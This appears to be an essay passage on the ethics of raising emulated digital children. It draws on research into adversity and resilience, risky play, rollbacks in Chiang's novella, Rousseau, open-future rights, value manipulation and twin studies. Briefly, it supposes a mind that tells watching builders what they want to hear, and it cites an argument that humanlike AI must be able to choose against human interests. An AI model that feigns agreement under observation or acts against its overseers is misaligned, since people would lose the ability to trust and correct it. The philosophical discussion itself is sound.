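More events generally went with worse mental health, but people with two to four events tended to do better than people with none. Let *x* be the number of events, on a scale that gives each further event less weight. The fitted curve for distress, in standard deviations above or below that of someone with no events, is

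−0.227*x* + 0.101*x*².

This is lowest, at −0.13, when *x* = 0.227 / (2 × 0.101) ≈ 1.1. The same calculation for the other measures gives the differences below. "High adversity" means more events than about 87 percent of respondents had.

| Measure | Best point on the curve, compared with no adversity | High adversity, compared with no adversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | 0.13 better | 0.38 worse |
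| Interference of poor health with work and social life | 0.26 better | 0.20 worse |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | 0.28 better | 0.07 worse |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 better | About the same |

People with some earlier adversity also reacted less to new misfortunes. An increase of one standard deviation in recent misfortunes was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more distress among people with no earlier adversity, 0.12 among people with high adversity, and close to zero among people in between.

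These benefits are modest, and they depend on a comparison with 194 people who reported none of the events on the survey's list. It would be surprising if none had ever happened to them, since their average age was 44 and the list included the illness of a loved one. Some may have forgotten events or not bothered to report them. They rated themselves as less conscientious than people with two to four events did, which would fit careless answering, although adjusting for personality did not change the curve. Seery and colleagues say that their data can't establish causation. The survey also counted events at any age, so it provides only indirect evidence about childhood.

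Later results are mixed. *What Doesn’t Kill You Makes You Stronger* describes a laboratory follow-up in which people with moderate adversity rated the pain of cold water as less intense. But in *Sensitization or inoculation*, Luo, Zhang and Roberts (2021) looked for a similar curve between early adversity and adult personality in two American samples of about 6,000 people each and did not find one. People who remembered more early adversity were more neurotic. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* also reports finding no steeling effect. *Childhood adversities and home atmosphere as determinants of resilience in old age*, a Finnish study, links more childhood adversity to less resilience decades later.

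Reacting less to trouble also doesn't mean being better off. In *Steeling or Sensitizing?*, Kok, Twisk and colleagues (2021) followed 2,069 older Dutch adults for up to 16 years. People who had lived through more bad events had a smaller rise in depressive symptoms after a new one, but they still had more symptoms overall. An owner who tested only how a digital mind reacted to a new shock could mistake a sad but steady mind for a healthy one.

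The most relevant study of young children is Davies, Cao and colleagues (2025), *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity*. Observers watched 238 preschoolers with their parents and rated how intrusive, detached or controlling the parents were. About a year later, the children of parents with moderate ratings were the best at understanding emotions and controlling their impulses. The families were mostly stable, with both parents at home, so "moderate" adversity meant something like an occasionally bossy or distracted father. Davies and colleagues also mention an earlier study that found a similar pattern when researchers measured stress and symptoms at the same time, but not when they used stress to predict later symptoms.

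### Risky play and overprotective parents

Children often seek out fear they can manage. Researchers use the term "risky play" for thrilling play that could cause an injury. The standard list in *Risky Outdoor Play and Adventure Education in Nature* includes climbing high, moving fast, using sharp tools, play-fighting, and going where adults can't see them. *Parent perceived barriers and facilitators of children's adventurous play in Britain* describes a theory that such play protects children against anxiety because they learn what fear and uncertainty feel like and that they can cope.

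The theory is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Child's Play* reports that children who played more adventurously had fewer symptoms of anxiety and low mood, and says more research is needed to establish which causes which. A 2026 review, *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years*, found only thirteen papers on mental health and well-being. Most had fewer than 130 participants, none was a randomised trial, and results varied considerably.

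It is hard to tell here which way the causation runs. In 1998, Richie Poulton and colleagues reported that New Zealand children who had injured themselves in falls between the ages of five and nine were less likely to fear heights at 18. The children might have learned from falling that heights are survivable, but it is at least as likely that fearless children climb more and therefore fall more.

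A randomised trial in New Zealand avoids this problem, although it measured bullying and happiness at school instead of anxiety. Victoria Farmer and colleagues (2017) assigned 16 primary schools either to make their playgrounds more challenging or to leave them unchanged. After two years, children at the schools with more challenging playgrounds were happier at school. They also reported more pushing and shoving, but were less likely to tell a teacher about it. They may have learned to handle rough play, or they may have stopped expecting adults to help.

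Research on overprotective parenting also has trouble separating cause from effect. Bryce McLeod and colleagues combined 47 studies in 2007 and found that parenting accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in children's anxiety. Parental control was more strongly linked to anxiety than rejection was. A 2010 twin study by Thalia Eley and colleagues suggested that much of the link between control and anxiety arises because anxious children prompt their mothers to take over.

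Better evidence comes from a treatment that changes only the parents' behaviour. In a 2020 trial, Eli Lebowitz and colleagues randomly assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders to cognitive behavioural therapy or to a programme for their parents. The parents learned to stop rearranging family life around their child's fears, while telling the child that they understood the fear and were confident he or she could cope. These children improved about as much as those who had therapy themselves. The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, and it included only children who were already anxious. Still, it suggests that carers can reduce sheltering and increase support at the same time.

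### When early stress makes later stress worse

Stress can also have the opposite effect, called stress sensitisation, in which early adversity makes a person react more strongly to later adversity. Researchers have tested for this in both the Romanian children in the Bucharest foster-care trial and those adopted by British families.

*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* (Wade, Zeanah and colleagues, 2019) counted stressful events in the lives of children in Bucharest at age 12 and measured their aggression and rule-breaking at 16. Each additional event was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in the usual-care group and 0.02 in the foster-care group. The difference was larger for events the child could not control, such as a death in the family, with increases of 0.32 in usual care and 0.05 in foster care. Because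 the trial assigned foster families at random, this is good evidence that a family can protect a child against later stress as well as improve the child's life at the time.

However, the groups were small. Judging by the confidence intervals, chance could easily explain the difference for all events, and the difference for uncontrollable events is only just too large to explain that way. Wade and colleagues also found no sensitisation for anxiety and depression.

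*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* looked at depression and anxiety among 170 of the adoptees in Britain, 70 of whom had spent more than six months in institutions. Long deprivation seemed to make these young adults more sensitive to trouble with other teenagers, such as bullying (*p* = 0.03), but not to stressful events in general. But the researchers ran six tests, pairing three kinds of event with two kinds of outcome. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below *p* = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

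Sensitisation after severe neglect is therefore possible but far from certain. It would be most troubling for a digital child whose carers had neglected it early on and then decided it needed toughening up.

### Dose, control and support

Dose is the simplest of three things that seem to separate useful stress from harmful stress. *Moderate maternal separation mitigates the altered synaptic transmission and neuronal activation* contrasts experiments that separated young rodents from their mothers for short and long periods. Daily separations of 15 minutes to an hour led to weaker stress responses later, while repeated separations of 3 to 24 hours led to anxiety and poorer learning. The squirrel monkeys' separations were also short, and they always ended with a reunion. At *s* = 100, a carer could easily make a separation too long by accident, because one subjective hour lasts only 36 calendar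 seconds.

Control also matters. In the classic experiments, two rats receive identical electric shocks, but only one can end them, by turning a wheel. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* describes how part of that rat's prefrontal cortex learns to quiet the brainstem cells that drive the stress response, and continues to do so during later stresses that the rat can't control. In an experiment that Seery and colleagues cite, infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their own food and water were also less fearful later. But in one human study, Kok and colleagues found that the steeling effect was weaker in people who felt in control of their lives, although they had expected it to be stronger. They suggest that accepting the limits of one's control may help people learn from misfortunes they can't prevent.

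Support during a stressful event can reduce the body's response to it. According to *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology*, a rat pup that receives a mild shock normally releases stress hormones, but its mother's presence, or even her smell alone, blocks the release. This is another reason to give an emulated infant's carer a simulated smell.

Nobody has a reliable method for using stress to build resilience, even in animals. *Seeding Stress Resilience through Inoculation* notes that researchers have used many different stresses to inoculate animals and to test them afterwards, and have not agreed on a standard model.

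### Why carers should not simply add hardship

Seery's survey doesn't show that the builders of a safe world should add suffering to it. The people surveyed met their misfortunes by chance, and nobody knows what would have happened if their parents had arranged them. A child who discovered that its carer had staged an accident would have had a stressful experience and would also have less reason to trust the carer. The best evidence for the value of support suggests that the loss of trust would outweigh any benefit from the stress.

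The findings also don't show that suffering itself builds robustness. Useful practice might come from new places, difficult tasks and small disappointments, which a child can face without terror or grief. A digital child in a safe world would still lose games and argue with its friends unless its builders went to great lengths to prevent it.

Chiang's character Derek makes a sensible version of this argument when he wants tutors to assign his digients homework. Ana asks why they should risk making the digients feel bad. Derek answers that his sister, who teaches children with Down syndrome, has seen parents hold their children back by shielding them from any chance of failure. He proposes to try homework and to stop if it only makes the digients unhappy. This hardship is small and reversible, and the digients have someone to complain to, but the researchers who imposed automated hardships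 on their islands offered neither help nor an adult to turn to.

Builders can also limit how bad an experience gets without preventing it. Chiang's digients have "pain circuit-breakers", which make torture impossible but still let a digient say its own version of "ow" when it hits something. Some pain is worth keeping because it warns of injury. Children with congenital insensitivity to pain lack that warning, and they often bite their tongues and walk on broken bones. But a limit on pain fails if someone can tamper with the software, and in the novella a hacker disables it to torture a stolen copy of somebody's pet digient.

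### Erasing a bad day

A rollback lets carers shelter a child from something that has already happened. In Chiang's story, a young digient called Lolly bumps into a toy bridge and swears. The company is days away from selling copies of her and can't sell a pet that swears. Its staff search their recordings and find that a trainer cursed loudly three days earlier. They restore every digient to its state before that outburst. This also erases everything else from those three days, such as the digients' discovery that they could roll downhill.

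A rollback is easiest to justify after an event that is severe, recent and beyond the child's control. Suppose a fault in the simulation traps an emulated six-year-old alone in the dark for an hour. The child could do nothing about it and had nobody to help, so it probably learned nothing useful, and the fright might make it more sensitive to later stress. If its carers restore a checkpoint from just before the fault, the child loses an hour but avoids any damage, which no treatment for a human child can achieve.

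The case against a rollback is that it erases whatever else the child learned or enjoyed in the same period, along with the experience of getting over the event. It also leaves the cause in place. In the novella, one owner twice restores a digient that has become disobedient, and each time the disobedience returns. Ana warns her that she could spend months on a digient "that never gets any older".

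A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose that carers save a checkpoint once a week and return to it whenever the child has a bad day. If each day goes well with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average number of days the child must live to complete one good week is

(1 − *q*⁷) / ((1 − *q*)*q*⁷).

If one day in twenty is bad, the child has to live 8.6 days on average to keep seven. If three days in ten are bad, and many toddlers have more than that, it has to live 37. With a checkpoint every evening, it would need only ten. Carers who want to erase bad days should therefore save often and go back as little as possible, but the child would still remember a life in which nothing had ever gone wrong.

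Checkpoints could make difficult challenges safer in a similar way, because carers could let a child try something frightening and restore the child from an earlier checkpoint if it failed. But if carers kept only the successes, they would produce a child who had never failed and did not know how to recover.

Rolling back one child also separates it from the others. After his owner suspends him for a month, a digient called Tibo insists that last month's outing was yesterday, and is sad when his friends convince him otherwise. Tibo only missed that month, but a child that is rolled back loses days that it lived through and that its friends still remember. The carers could roll back all the child's friends too, as the company did with Lolly's, but then all of them would lose those days.

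In the story's hardest case, the digients Marco and Polo have a bitter argument and ask Derek to return them to how they were the week before it. They tell him that waiting hasn't helped, and Marco asks why he wants them to stay angry forever. Derek refuses because he wants them to forgive each other, then worries that he has made the wrong decision. The steeling research seems to support him, since a quarrel between friends is moderate, partly under their control, and happens with a trusted adult nearby. But he can't know that it will do them any good, and they are the ones who have to be miserable in the meantime. The request would be more persuasive from an older child who understood what else from that week would be lost.

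### Filtered text and varied simulations

Artificial learners offer a loose parallel to sheltering, because their designers can remove harmful material before training starts. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered the training data of several language models to remove text that might help someone make biological weapons. The models still lacked this knowledge after 300 million tokens of later training on such text, and their other abilities did not suffer. Filtering limited what the models knew, but they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them.

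Some exposure to abusive text can make a model easier to correct. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of abusive posts from the forum 4chan. Models trained on more abuse produced more of it at first, but they also represented it more distinctly internally. When the researchers suppressed that representation, models trained with about 10 percent abusive data were less toxic than models trained only on the clean text. Adding good examples may also help, as Cameron Tice and colleagues reported in 2026 that extra training text about well-behaved AI systems cut a model's rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent.

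Roboticists have found that varied simulations can prepare a machine for the physical world. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn a block to a series of positions. The physical hand typically managed 13 turns in a row if friction, weights, delays and other features had varied randomly during training, and none if they had stayed fixed. The varied training took about 100 years of simulated experience and the fixed training about three, so this sort of robustness would be hard to combine with a compressed childhood.

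As far as anyone can tell, none of these systems had to suffer. A language model that trains on insults isn't the target of them, and a robot hand that practises with slippery blocks isn't frightened. The experiments support giving an artificial learner varied surroundings and some knowledge of bad behaviour, but they are not evidence about whether an emulated child would benefit from fear or grief.

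## Designed environments, deception and a mind's own values

The best-known designed childhood is a fictional one in *Emile* (1762), by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A tutor raises a boy from infancy to marriage and secretly arranges much of what happens to him. To teach Emile about property, the tutor helps him plant beans in a plot where the gardener has already sown melons. Emile waters the beans until he finds them dug up, and the angry gardener tells him that his planting had ruined the melons. When Emile is old enough to marry, the tutor takes him to search for a wife but has already chosen her. Rousseau advises letting the pupil believe he is in charge, because no subjection is "so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom."

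Rousseau didn't think a tutor could ever do this perfectly. In his account, a child learns from nature (the growth of its own abilities), from things and from people. Nobody can control nature, and we can control things only partly. Even people are hard to control, because nobody can direct everything that those around a child say and do. The builders of a digital mind's childhood might control all three.

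### Teaching and manipulating

Every upbringing shapes values, and most people would blame a parent who refused to teach a child any morals. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that some ways of changing a person's preferences are wrong because of the method. It is wrong to hypnotise a man without his consent to remove his taste for whisky, but fine to tell him that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer, even though either might stop him drinking. Similarly, a parent who brainwashes a child until she can't think for herself damages her ability to make decisions, whatever the parent wants her to believe.

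Small children can't weigh evidence, so their carers have to rely on praise, example and habit. It makes more sense to judge these methods by their later effects. If a child can examine a value when she is older, and give it up if she finds it mistaken, her carers have taught her rather than programmed her.

It also helps to ask whether she would keep the value if she found out how she got it. Emile could learn that the bean plot was a set-up and still see why people shouldn't dig up one another's crops. His love for his wife might suffer more if it depended partly on believing he had found her himself. Rousseau's tutor does eventually tell Emile how he has raised him. A carer who could never risk telling a child this is probably manipulating the child.

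### The right to an open future

In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. Adults have rights that small children can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion, but Feinberg thought other people could violate these rights in advance. In his example, cutting off a two-month-old baby's legs would violate its right to walk down the street, although it is still too young to walk.

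Millum reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Adults have rights that protect certain choices, such as which religion to practise.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for someone without a very strong reason.
3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
4. So nobody may make those choices for them once they have grown up.
5. So nobody may make those choices for them now.

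The usual test case concerns Amish families in Wisconsin who took their children out of school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until 16. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), six U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the parents. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in part, complained that the opinions were "full of talk about the power of the parents" and insisted that children had constitutional interests of their own (quoted in Foster, *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*, 2009).

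According to Morgan (1986), Justice Douglas thought that the wishes of one pupil, Frieda Yoder, should be decisive in *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*. Justice Potter Stewart replied that nothing in the record showed the children disagreeing with their parents about religion. But an Amish upbringing had shaped what the children wanted, so their agreement proves less than it seems to. A digital child's agreement would prove even less if its builders had designed everything it knew.

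Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, says that in this case a fifteen-year-old had no right to decide about her own education. This complaint is fair, but it concerns what a teenager wants now, while Feinberg's right is also supposed to protect babies. Justice Byron White's point fits Feinberg's right better. He noted that many Amish children left the faith as adults and then had to make their way in the larger world.

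Millum thinks Feinberg's argument fails at the last step. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A baby has decided nothing about religion, so there is no decision to respect. Cutting off a baby's legs is wrong, but it is already an assault on the baby, and it destroys an ability rather than ruling out a few particular walks.

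The right also demands too much if it covers every option. Suppose a sect admits only people who were baptised as infants. A father who turns down a free baptism closes that option to his daughter for ever, yet few people would say that he has wronged her. Most philosophers who cite the right therefore settle for a reasonable range of options. Millum finds this sensible, but says that Feinberg's argument can't be used to decide which options belong in it. *No right to an open future* (Millum, 2025) concludes that any justified part of such claims rests on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.

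The child's interests are enough to justify asking a lot of the builders. Human parents close off many options because they run out of time and money. Copying a library into a simulation costs almost nothing, so builders who left out a book would usually have to explain why.

The more serious gap is that Feinberg's derivation doesn't protect the child's preferences. Millum points out that an adult's rights don't forbid other people to influence the adult's preferences, so a right derived from them can't forbid parents to shape a child's. The builders could therefore leave every door in the simulation unlocked and make sure that the child never wanted to go through one, without violating the right Feinberg derives.

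### Values that someone else installed

Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about people whose values come from a manipulator. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) sets out the standard cases. In one, by Alfred Mele, a very gentle woman called Sally goes to sleep, and psychologists replace her values with those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up with her memory intact and is surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour. She thinks it over, finds that the wish fits all her values, and kills him.

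In another of Mele's cases, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her world is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact state. So she creates a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about.

Many philosophers use such cases to argue about determinism:

1. The manipulated person is not responsible for the action.
2. In a deterministic world, ordinary people don't differ from the manipulated person in any way that affects responsibility.
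3. So in a deterministic world, ordinary people are not responsible for what they do.

Derk Pereboom tries to establish the second premise through a series of cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains, he begins with a man whose brain scientists control from moment to moment. He then moves to a man whom they programmed long in advance, to one strongly indoctrinated from early childhood, and finally to one who grew up normally in a deterministic world. If no step changes whether the man is responsible, the last man is no more responsible than the first.

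Harry Frankfurt accepts the comparison and draws the opposite conclusion. Circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and he thinks it makes no difference whether a manipulator arranged any of them, so the manipulated man is responsible too. Michael McKenna argues more cautiously, starting with the normally raised man. He thinks an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this man is responsible, and should therefore keep an open mind about the others.

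Other philosophers reject the comparison, saying that the psychologists bypassed Sally's own ability to consider and revise her values, which doesn't happen to most of us. This fits the common reaction to Sally, but it doesn't apply to Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any abilities to bypass. Mickelson considers another explanation, that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. Nobody else did either, so on this view no one has free will, however they grew up.

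A digital child would resemble Ernie more than Sally, but its builders wouldn't need a goddess's foresight. They could save one infant as a checkpoint, run its childhood many times with small differences, and keep the run that produced the adult they wanted. Suppose one childhood in a hundred produces an adult who wants nothing more than to guard a warehouse. With 300 runs, the chance of getting at least one such adult is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent. In the run they keep, perhaps nobody ever lied to the child or altered its mind, and it thought hard before choosing its career.

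By Frankfurt's standard, the guard's values are as much its own as anyone's are. That seems right, since a child who came to the same values by luck could have lived exactly the same life. But this doesn't excuse the builders, just as an arsonist isn't excused because lightning could have burned down the same house. The reply that ordinary children don't choose their values either may show that a designed child can own its values, but it doesn't justify choosing them for profit.

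Marco, one of the digients in Chiang's novella, makes a version of this reply. A company offers to buy a copy of him and change what the copy enjoys to suit its customers. Derek, who raised Marco, is uneasy about this, and Marco says that his makers already chose what he likes. The story supports his claim. The company that bred the digients wanted agreeable pets, so it stopped breeding from any genome whose digients seemed particularly resentful. Its developers also edited the digients' "reward map" to make them enjoy many kinds of virtual food, and the company charged owners each time they made some.

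Marco is right that his present tastes have no purer origin than the new ones would. But the copy would begin with Marco's memories and wishes, so the buyer would be changing an existing person, as the psychologists changed Sally, rather than deciding what a new one will be like. It is also hard to know how much weight his consent deserves, because his makers bred him to be agreeable.

### The freedom to change one's mind

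In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) argue that the history of a value matters. They imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. It takes immense pleasure in dying this way, and it knows and approves that its makers gave it this wish.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare Sun Probe with Second Probe, which starts life as a robot child with loving robot parents. Second Probe goes to school, outgrows its childish values and eventually decides to become a solar scientist. By the time it dives into the Sun, it may differ from Sun Probe only in its memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is more autonomous, because it had a long time to compare other values and ways of living. Sun Probe knows the truth about its wish but never had a chance to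 examine that wish. On their view, Emile's tutor would likewise not have done enough by telling him the truth at the end.

Their other argument, from humility, is that creators may be wrong about what is worth wanting, and a mind that can reason as well as a human might come to understand this better than they did. Giving it that ability without the opportunity to use it would be "a teasing half-gift." Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that any AI with a humanlike capacity to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and possibly change them.

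Carers could still teach a digital child to be kind and honest, provided that they also gave it reasons it could later check and let it meet people who lived differently. Eighteen years among companions who all agreed with one another would not be enough. The search for a warehouse guard is harder to judge, because the guard may have had both time and alternatives. But the builders would have discarded its childhood if it had chosen differently, so it is doubtful that they gave it any freedom.

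Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that the policy has a drawback, because a mind that can reject its creators' values would be less useful and more dangerous than one whose values stay fixed. They say it might be wise never to create such a mind. *Against Safety and Alignment* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) says that humanlike AI systems must be able to choose against human interests. Anyone who thinks such a system could threaten humanity has a strong reason to object. The builders could reduce the danger by letting the child question its values before it has any power outside the simulation. However, a clever child might guess that the builders were watching and say what they wanted to hear.

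### How long a family's influence lasts

How much builders could determine a child's values depends partly on how strongly upbringing shapes them. Twin studies offer an estimate for humans. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, and fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, but twins of both kinds usually grow up together.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier twin study of authoritarianism, a preference for obedience and established conventions. After correction for measurement error, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.88 and fraternal twins' at 0.60. By the simplest method, genes account for 56 percent of the variation, or 2 × (0.88 − 0.60), and whatever the twins shared while growing up accounts for 32 percent, or 2 × 0.60 − 0.88. The 32 percent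 is probably too high, because people tend to marry partners with similar views (the parents' scores correlated at 0.45), which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically than the method assumes.

Family influence on political attitudes seems to peak in the late teens. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, followed twins through childhood and adolescence and compared them with adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, and the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. Genes began to have a substantial influence in the early twenties among those who had left home, and this influence continued throughout adult life.

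In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues reported a similar shift for religion. They asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in religiousness in childhood and 44 percent in adulthood, while the share due to a common upbringing fell from 56 to 18 percent. The twins reported their childhood religiousness from memory, which makes the comparison less reliable than one that follows the same people over time.

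Genes probably affect whether someone becomes a conservative or a Methodist only indirectly. People who have left home can choose friends, news and churches that suit their temperament, so inherited differences can affect their views more.

Some parental influence lasts into adulthood, though. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (2021) examined 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it measured, parents influenced their children in ways that genes did not explain. This influence was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, while religiousness was among the attitudes with the largest genetic effects. *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, found that people were more than twice as likely to stand for political office if a parent had done so. Upbringing and factors from before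 birth contributed about equally to this difference.

The fading also isn't universal. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They expected genes to matter more for authoritarianism in the older groups, but found no significant difference. Influences shared only by the twins were larger in adulthood. But the researchers measured authoritarianism with just four questions and compared different people at each age, so they could have missed a modest change.

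None of these studies can measure the effect of something that every family has in common. Nearly all American twins grow up believing that slavery is wrong, so a twin study would find hardly any variation to explain, even though their society taught them this. Similarly, Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues concluded in 1999 that people's religious denomination depends mainly on culture, although genes affect how devout they are. The builders of a simulation would choose the whole culture, including which religions existed, so the limited influence of ordinary parents is a poor guide to what the builders could do.

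### Growing up in a closed community

Closed religious communities are a better parallel because almost everyone around the child agrees. These communities vary widely in how many of their children stay. Donald Kraybill and his co-authors estimate in *The Amish* (2013) that about 85 percent of Amish children eventually join the church. By contrast, in a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 66 percent of American adults who had grown up as Jehovah's Witnesses no longer identified with the group.

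Most Amish children attend Amish schools, while Witness children usually go to school with everyone else, which may explain part of the difference. But the two groups differ in many other ways. Staying also doesn't prove belief, because a person who leaves may lose family, work and a home.

For their book *Escaping Utopia* (2018), Janja Lalich and Karla McLaren interviewed 65 people who had grown up in 39 cultic groups. Many had got out with little help and then had to learn how ordinary life worked, often without the relatives they had left behind. Their stories show that even a very controlling childhood doesn't always fix a person's values for life. We can't tell from them how often people break away, because Lalich and McLaren didn't interview those who stayed, and people who leave and settle in easily may be less inclined to talk about it.

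### A childhood with no outside

Even the strictest of these groups had neighbours and passing strangers, but a digital child might have none. If it was inclined to doubt what its carers taught, it would find no friend who shared the doubt and no book that explained it. Its builders might detect the doubt in its stored mental state and rewrite the next day's lesson before it had mentioned the doubt to anyone. Family influence on humans probably weakens because young people find other company, so in a closed simulation the carers' influence might stay as strong as a human family's is at seventeen.

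Beliefs that nobody has challenged can be easy to weaken. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested beliefs that students took for granted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale of agreement, students who read no attack on these beliefs averaged 12.6, and those who read one averaged 6.6. Reading supporting arguments before the attack raised the average only to 7.4, while reading some objections together with answers to them raised it to 10.3.

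These were mild beliefs and short-term effects, and people may defend a religion harder than a belief about toothbrushing. Still, if builders removed every opposing argument from a child's world, the child might give up many of its beliefs soon after leaving that world.

Another weakness of a designed world is that its inhabitants are not independent witnesses. Suppose a child thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and ten companions then say it is true. If each is right 80 percent of the time and judges independently, the odds in favour rise to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. If the child later learns that one author wrote all ten opinions, it should count them as one witness, and the odds fall to four to one. If the author would have written the same opinions whether or not the claim was true, they are not evidence for it.

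A human teenager who catches a parent lying can check the parent's other claims with teachers, friends and strangers, but a digital child who learns it was deceived about living in a simulation might have nobody left to ask. It could reject good values along with bad ones, or trust the first outsider who was honest about the simulation.

### A virtual world need not be a lie

A physical environment can be deceptive. In the film *The Truman Show* (1998), a man grows up in a physical town without realizing that everybody he knows is an actor. A digital child, by contrast, could live in a simulated house and know that it was simulated.

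The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual things are real. A virtual tree exists as a pattern of data in a computer. It has effects, since a child can bump into it, and it doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. It is made of bits, but ordinary trees are made of particles that look nothing like trees either.

Someone who puts on a headset for an hour might mistake a virtual tree for a wooden one. But a child who has always lived in the simulation learned the word "tree" from virtual trees, so it is right when it says there is a tree in the garden.

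Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman objected in 2019 that virtual things are better understood as fictions, like a stick that children pretend is a sword. This is plausible for visitors who play along with a game, but much less so for a digital child, who isn't pretending and can't leave the virtual world.

Chalmers also contrasts virtual worlds with the experience machine, which Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. Nozick's machine gives people preprogrammed experiences, whereas people in an ordinary virtual world make real choices and meet one another. If the builders of a childhood decided in advance how every episode would end, the child's life would be closer to life in Nozick's machine.

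Even if Chalmers is right about trees, companions can still deceive a child. If a scripted playmate tells a child "I missed you" but can't miss anyone, the child acquires a false belief about a friend. The playmate would be harmless if the child knew it was a kind of talking toy.

Carers can also leave things unexplained without deceiving a child, as when they haven't yet explained computers to a three-year-old. But if an older child asks what is beyond the hills and they answer "nothing", they are deceiving it.

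### People who learn late that they were adopted

The closest human evidence on discovering a hidden origin comes from adoptees whose parents didn't tell them for years that they were adopted. In 2019, Amanda Baden and colleagues published a survey of 254 adopted adults. Those who found out at age three or later reported more distress and lower life satisfaction than those who found out earlier, even after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had known. Everyone in the survey was adopted, so adoption alone can't explain the difference.

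People who learn as adults that they were adopted often say they feel betrayed, especially when other relatives had known all along. Some begin to wonder what else in their childhood was untrue. They seem to be reacting to the lie at least as much as to the adoption.

But the evidence is weak in some respects. Participants in such surveys are volunteers, and someone who learned of their adoption at 40 and didn't much mind has little reason to take part. People who never found out can't take part. Parents who hide an adoption may also be more secretive or ashamed in general, which could affect their children whether or not they find out.

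A British study reduces the problem of volunteers by following families from the children's infancy. In 2023, Susan Golombok and colleagues reported on 65 families with 20-year-olds born through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy. Among mothers who had told their children about their origins by age seven, 7 percent reported problems in family relationships, compared with 22 percent of those who told them later. The groups were small and parents chose when to tell, so this evidence is only suggestive.

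A digital child might take such a discovery harder. An adoptee who learns the truth at 30 still knows that the house and the neighbours were real. A digital child could learn all at once that its friends were scripts and that its accidents had been planned as lessons. It would be far safer for carers to tell the child early and often, before it believes anything else. Children grow up knowing that they live on a ball of rock in empty space, and few find this upsetting. A digital child could probably get used to the idea that its world runs on a computer in a larger world.

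Builders could keep the secret far longer than adoptive parents can. If a child has a 5 percent chance of discovering the truth each year, the secret has a 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 40 percent chance of lasting eighteen years. But builders with checkpoints could undo every discovery by restoring the child to an earlier state. The child would then seem content and have no memory of objecting. An inspector would have to search the builders' records of the erased periods to find out whether it had minded.

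## What the creators of a digital child would owe it

A company that creates a digital child would owe it at least what parents owe their children, even if the child would never have existed without the company. This claim needs an argument because a well-known puzzle in philosophy seems to show that people have no grounds to complain about the conditions of their creation.

### Who is wronged if the alternative was no child

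Suppose a company will pay for a digital child only if it grows up at *s* = 1,000 with carers who live at ordinary speed. The child is lonely for eighteen subjective years, but as an adult it is glad to be alive. When it complains, the company replies:

1. We wrong you only if we make you worse off than you would otherwise have been.
2. If we hadn't run this childhood, you would never have existed.
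3. Your life is worth living, so you are no worse off than if you had never existed.
4. So we haven't wronged you.

Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited until she was older, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so waiting would not have helped the first one.

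David Boonin argued in 2014 that we should accept the conclusion, however odd it sounds. Parfit instead thought that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle explains why the girl should wait, and why a company that can create either a lonely child or a different, happier one should create the happier one. But it doesn't cover a choice between a lonely child and no child.

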